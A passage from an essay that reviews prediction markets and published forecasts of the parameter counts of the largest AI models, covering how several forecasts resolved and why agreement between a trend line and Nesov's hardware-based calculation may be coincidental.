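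A market on the forecasting site Manifold, *Weights in largest open-weight AI model before July 2026?* (2025), gives a cleaner result because it concerned only public weights. In November 2025, when Kimi K2 was the largest open-weight model at 1 trillion parameters, it asked how large the record would be by the end of June 2026. Traders gave probabilities of 82% for at least 1.5 trillion, 65% for 2 trillion, 54% for 2.5 trillion, 46% for 3 trillion and 21% for 5 trillion, so their median was about 2.75 trillion.

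The largest model in the public record at the deadline was DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, 26 days later. The median forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7 at the deadline, but it was almost exact once Kimi K3 was out. Only three people had traded, so the result is little evidence of how skilled forecasters are in general. It shows how much a forecast of the largest model depends on a single release date, even over eight months.

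### Questions that nobody can settle

Manifold's market *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* still stood at 93% in 2026, after the model's release. The rules require confirmation from OpenAI, Microsoft or someone who worked for them, and the creator intends to leave the market open until 2030 if none comes. If errors in Li's recall test are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the test would put the probability at about 83%, but an outside estimate cannot resolve the market.

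Erdil's first forecast has the same problem. He gave an 80% probability that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. The evidence suggests that GPT-5 does. Li's estimate of 2.0 trillion is slightly above GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion, and comparing the two models' recall scores (76.5% for GPT-5 and 68.6% for GPT-4) makes GPT-5 about three times as large. However, the same formula gives GPT-4 only 620 billion parameters, about a third of the rumoured size, so at least one of these figures is badly wrong. Musk's comparison implies 3 trillion for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which would support the forecast, while Llama 4 Maverick's 400 billion counts against it. The forecast is probably right, but the estimates are too uncertain to score it.

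Erdil's second forecast, a 60% probability of less than tenfold growth in three years, comes due in 2028. If the new generation had about 2 trillion parameters, the threshold is about 20 trillion. Nesov's 30-trillion-parameter model for 2027 would exceed it, so the two forecasts conflict. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether the threshold has been crossed, although a factor of 10 is easier to detect than a factor of 2. Even with full disclosure, Erdil's two forecasts are too few to show whether events he assigns an 80% probability happen 80% of the time.

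In late 2025, Nesov thought that Google's Ironwood chips would make flagship models with "tens of trillions" of parameters possible by the end of 2026 or the start of 2027, about ten times larger than those then on sale. He named Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5 as candidates. By mid-2026 he had lowered his figure for 2026 to 10 trillion and put 30 trillion in 2027, a delay of about a year. He had claimed only that such models were possible and gave no probability, so a small Gemini 4 would not refute his claim.

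Nesov's estimate of what Nvidia's hardware could serve moved in the opposite direction, and by more. In 2025 he thought a GB200 rack, with 14 TB of memory, made models of 4 to 8 trillion parameters feasible. In 2026 his limit for the same racks was 27 trillion. Half of one rack's memory holds 7 trillion weights at 8 bits each. Storing them at 4 bits doubles that number, and adding a second rack doubles it again, which accounts for the whole change. In 2025 he would have given a very narrow range for the rack's memory, but that range would not have shown how far his limit would move.

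In 2025, he predicted with low confidence that GPT-5 and Grok 4 would each have 1 to 2 trillion parameters, based on the size of eight-chip servers. This can be partly checked against Li's estimate for GPT-5, which is at the top of that range, and the size Musk implied for Grok 4, which is one and a half times the upper end.

When a developer doesn't disclose a figure, forecasters can agree to use a third party's estimate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative does this in a question about training runs of at least 10²⁷ FLOP. If the developer gives no figure, the organisers wait for Epoch AI's estimate. This could also work for parameter counts, but forecasters would then be predicting the third party's estimate as much as the model's actual size. Li's 90% intervals run from a third of his estimate to three times it, so estimation error would often determine whether a model was counted as above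 or below a threshold of 2 trillion parameters.

### When a forecast comes true for the wrong model

In February 2020, Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* The community gave it a 90% probability, and Metaculus resolved it as yes in March 2022, almost four years before the deadline. This is the most successful forecast about very large models, but it does not concern any of the models in dispute.

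No language model on sale was anywhere near that size, but two kinds of system came close to fitting the wording. *Persia* (2021) describes software for training recommender models, which predict what a user will want to see, and reports scaling it to 100 trillion parameters. Most of the weights in such a model are in lookup tables. The Decoder reports that Chinese researchers trained an MoE model with 1.93 trillion parameters on a Sunway supercomputer and demonstrated that their framework could handle 174 trillion. That demonstration tested a computer system, which is far short of producing a finished model that performs well.

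Later questions were meant to be stricter. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) excluded sparse models, and the community's probability was 28%, later falling to 15%. The largest dense model in the public record has 540 billion parameters. A trader in Manifold's *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists* asked whether 1,400 copies of Llama 2, merged into one MoE model and briefly trained, would count, and was told that they would if the total reached 100 trillion.

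The widest range comes from a question that allows every kind of model. Metaculus' *How many billions of parameters will the largest machine learning model trained* (2020) covers training before 2030. Its median was about 1,010 trillion parameters in 2025, down from an earlier 2,080 trillion. The middle half of the community's probability in 2025 ran from 190 to 7,010 trillion, a 37-fold range. These forecasts don't necessarily support Nesov's 650 trillion in 2029, because the largest model could be a recommender even if language models didn't grow at all.

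### Errors in the inputs and changes of method

A range on an input covers a future surprise only if the surprise amounts to a different value of that input. The move to Chinchilla scaling in 2022 is a borderline case. Gopher had about one training token per parameter and Chinchilla had 20. The formula for plentiful text can represent this change as an increase in r, the number of training tokens per parameter. At the same compute, the increase makes a model about 4.3 times smaller, close to the actual fourfold difference between the two. But a forecaster in 2021 would have taken r from the models of the day, perhaps with a factor of 2 either way, and 20 would have been far outside that range.

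The formula has no term for the rush of users in 2023, or for distillation, synthetic data and long reasoning, the other causes that Erdil gives for smaller models. A forecaster in 2021 could therefore have widened the range of every input and still have missed these changes.

Trend lines perform even worse. The line from GPT-3 to GPT-4 passes through only two points, so it fits them exactly and leaves no scatter from which to calculate an error. Adding GPT-1 changes the slope, but it stays positive. The GPT series grew over every interval up to March 2023, so no statistical method could have predicted a tenfold fall from it.

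Past breaks in the trend give a crude estimate of the chance of another. There have been three since 2018, or about one every three years. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more before the end of 2028 is about 50%. That figure could easily be 30% or 70%, because the count depends on hindsight and on what qualifies as a break. The jump after 2020 and the fall after GPT-4 each changed model sizes roughly tenfold, more than changing any single input does in the sensitivity table.

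*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is unusual in projecting a fall in model size. It supplements AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in which a leading company finishes a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2027. That is about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute, from which Dean "naively" predicts a model with about 10 trillion active parameters. The size then falls to 5 trillion in the third quarter and 2 trillion by the end of the year, while the model keeps getting more capable. In the scenario, AI systems do much of the research and find ways to distil the same abilities into smaller models.

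The figures are dense-equivalent, meaning the size of a dense model that would cost as much to run, so multiplying them by a sparsity factor would be a mistake. Dean also warns that this part of the forecast depends heavily on the scenario's fast progress. The 10 trillion figure is nonetheless close to the 7.9 trillion active parameters Nesov projects for a run of the same size a year later.

Dean's compute figures are easier to check than the model sizes, and so far they look too high. The supplement includes a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP ending in February 2026. The largest run known to Epoch AI that July was Grok 4, which used about an eighth as much compute, though closed developers may have trained something larger without disclosing it. If the compute arrives late, the projected 10 trillion parameters should too, but the later fall to 2 trillion depends on discoveries whose timing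 nobody can extrapolate from past trends.

### Why two matching numbers may mean little

Extending the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 gives about 245 trillion parameters at the end of 2028, and Nesov's calculation from chips and text gives 240 trillion. The two methods share almost no inputs, so the match looks like strong confirmation. It is much less impressive when the other years are included:

| Year | Trend line, end of year | Nesov's calculation | Line divided by calculation |
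|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 45T | 10T | 4.5 |
| 2027 | 105T | 30T | 3.5 |
| 2028 | 245T | 240T | 1.0 |
| 2029 | 570T | 650T | 0.9 |
| 2030 | 1,330T | 790T | 1.7 |
| 2031 | 3,100T | 1,400T | 2.2 |

The two series cross around 2028 because Nesov's figure jumps eightfold in one year, mostly through the move to 30x sparsity. At 8x sparsity, his method gives 75 trillion, and the two series no longer match. The trend line had already overestimated public models by a factor of 12. Dividing it by 12 gives about 20 trillion for the end of 2028, close to the 24 trillion in the last row of the sensitivity table. A sceptic can therefore argue that the same two methods also agree at a tenth of the size.

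With ranges this wide, some agreement is likely by chance. If two unrelated forecasts were each equally likely to fall anywhere between 2 and 245 trillion parameters on a logarithmic scale, they would be within a factor of 1.5 of each other about one time in six. Three historical windows and five cases of the formula make 15 pairs, so a couple of close matches would be unsurprising even if neither method had any predictive value.

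A forecaster in 2021 who knew GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Nesov's estimate, and used Gopher's ratio of tokens to parameters would have predicted a dense model with 1.8 trillion parameters, which matches the rumoured total. But GPT-4 was also rumoured to be a mixture of experts. If it used about an eighth of its weights for each token, as Nesov assumes, the prediction was about eight times too high for the number of active parameters. The prediction matches the rumoured total only because the forecaster's errors about tokens and sparsity happen to cancel.

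The two methods' agreement about 2028 would be stronger evidence if both had predicted earlier sizes well, or if they also agreed on the years in between, but they differ on 2027. A flagship with a confirmed size near 30 trillion parameters at the end of that year would favour Nesov's calculation, and one near 100 trillion would favour the unadjusted trend line. If the largest models still have only a few trillion parameters then, both methods' estimates were too high, and their agreement about 2028 can be ignored.
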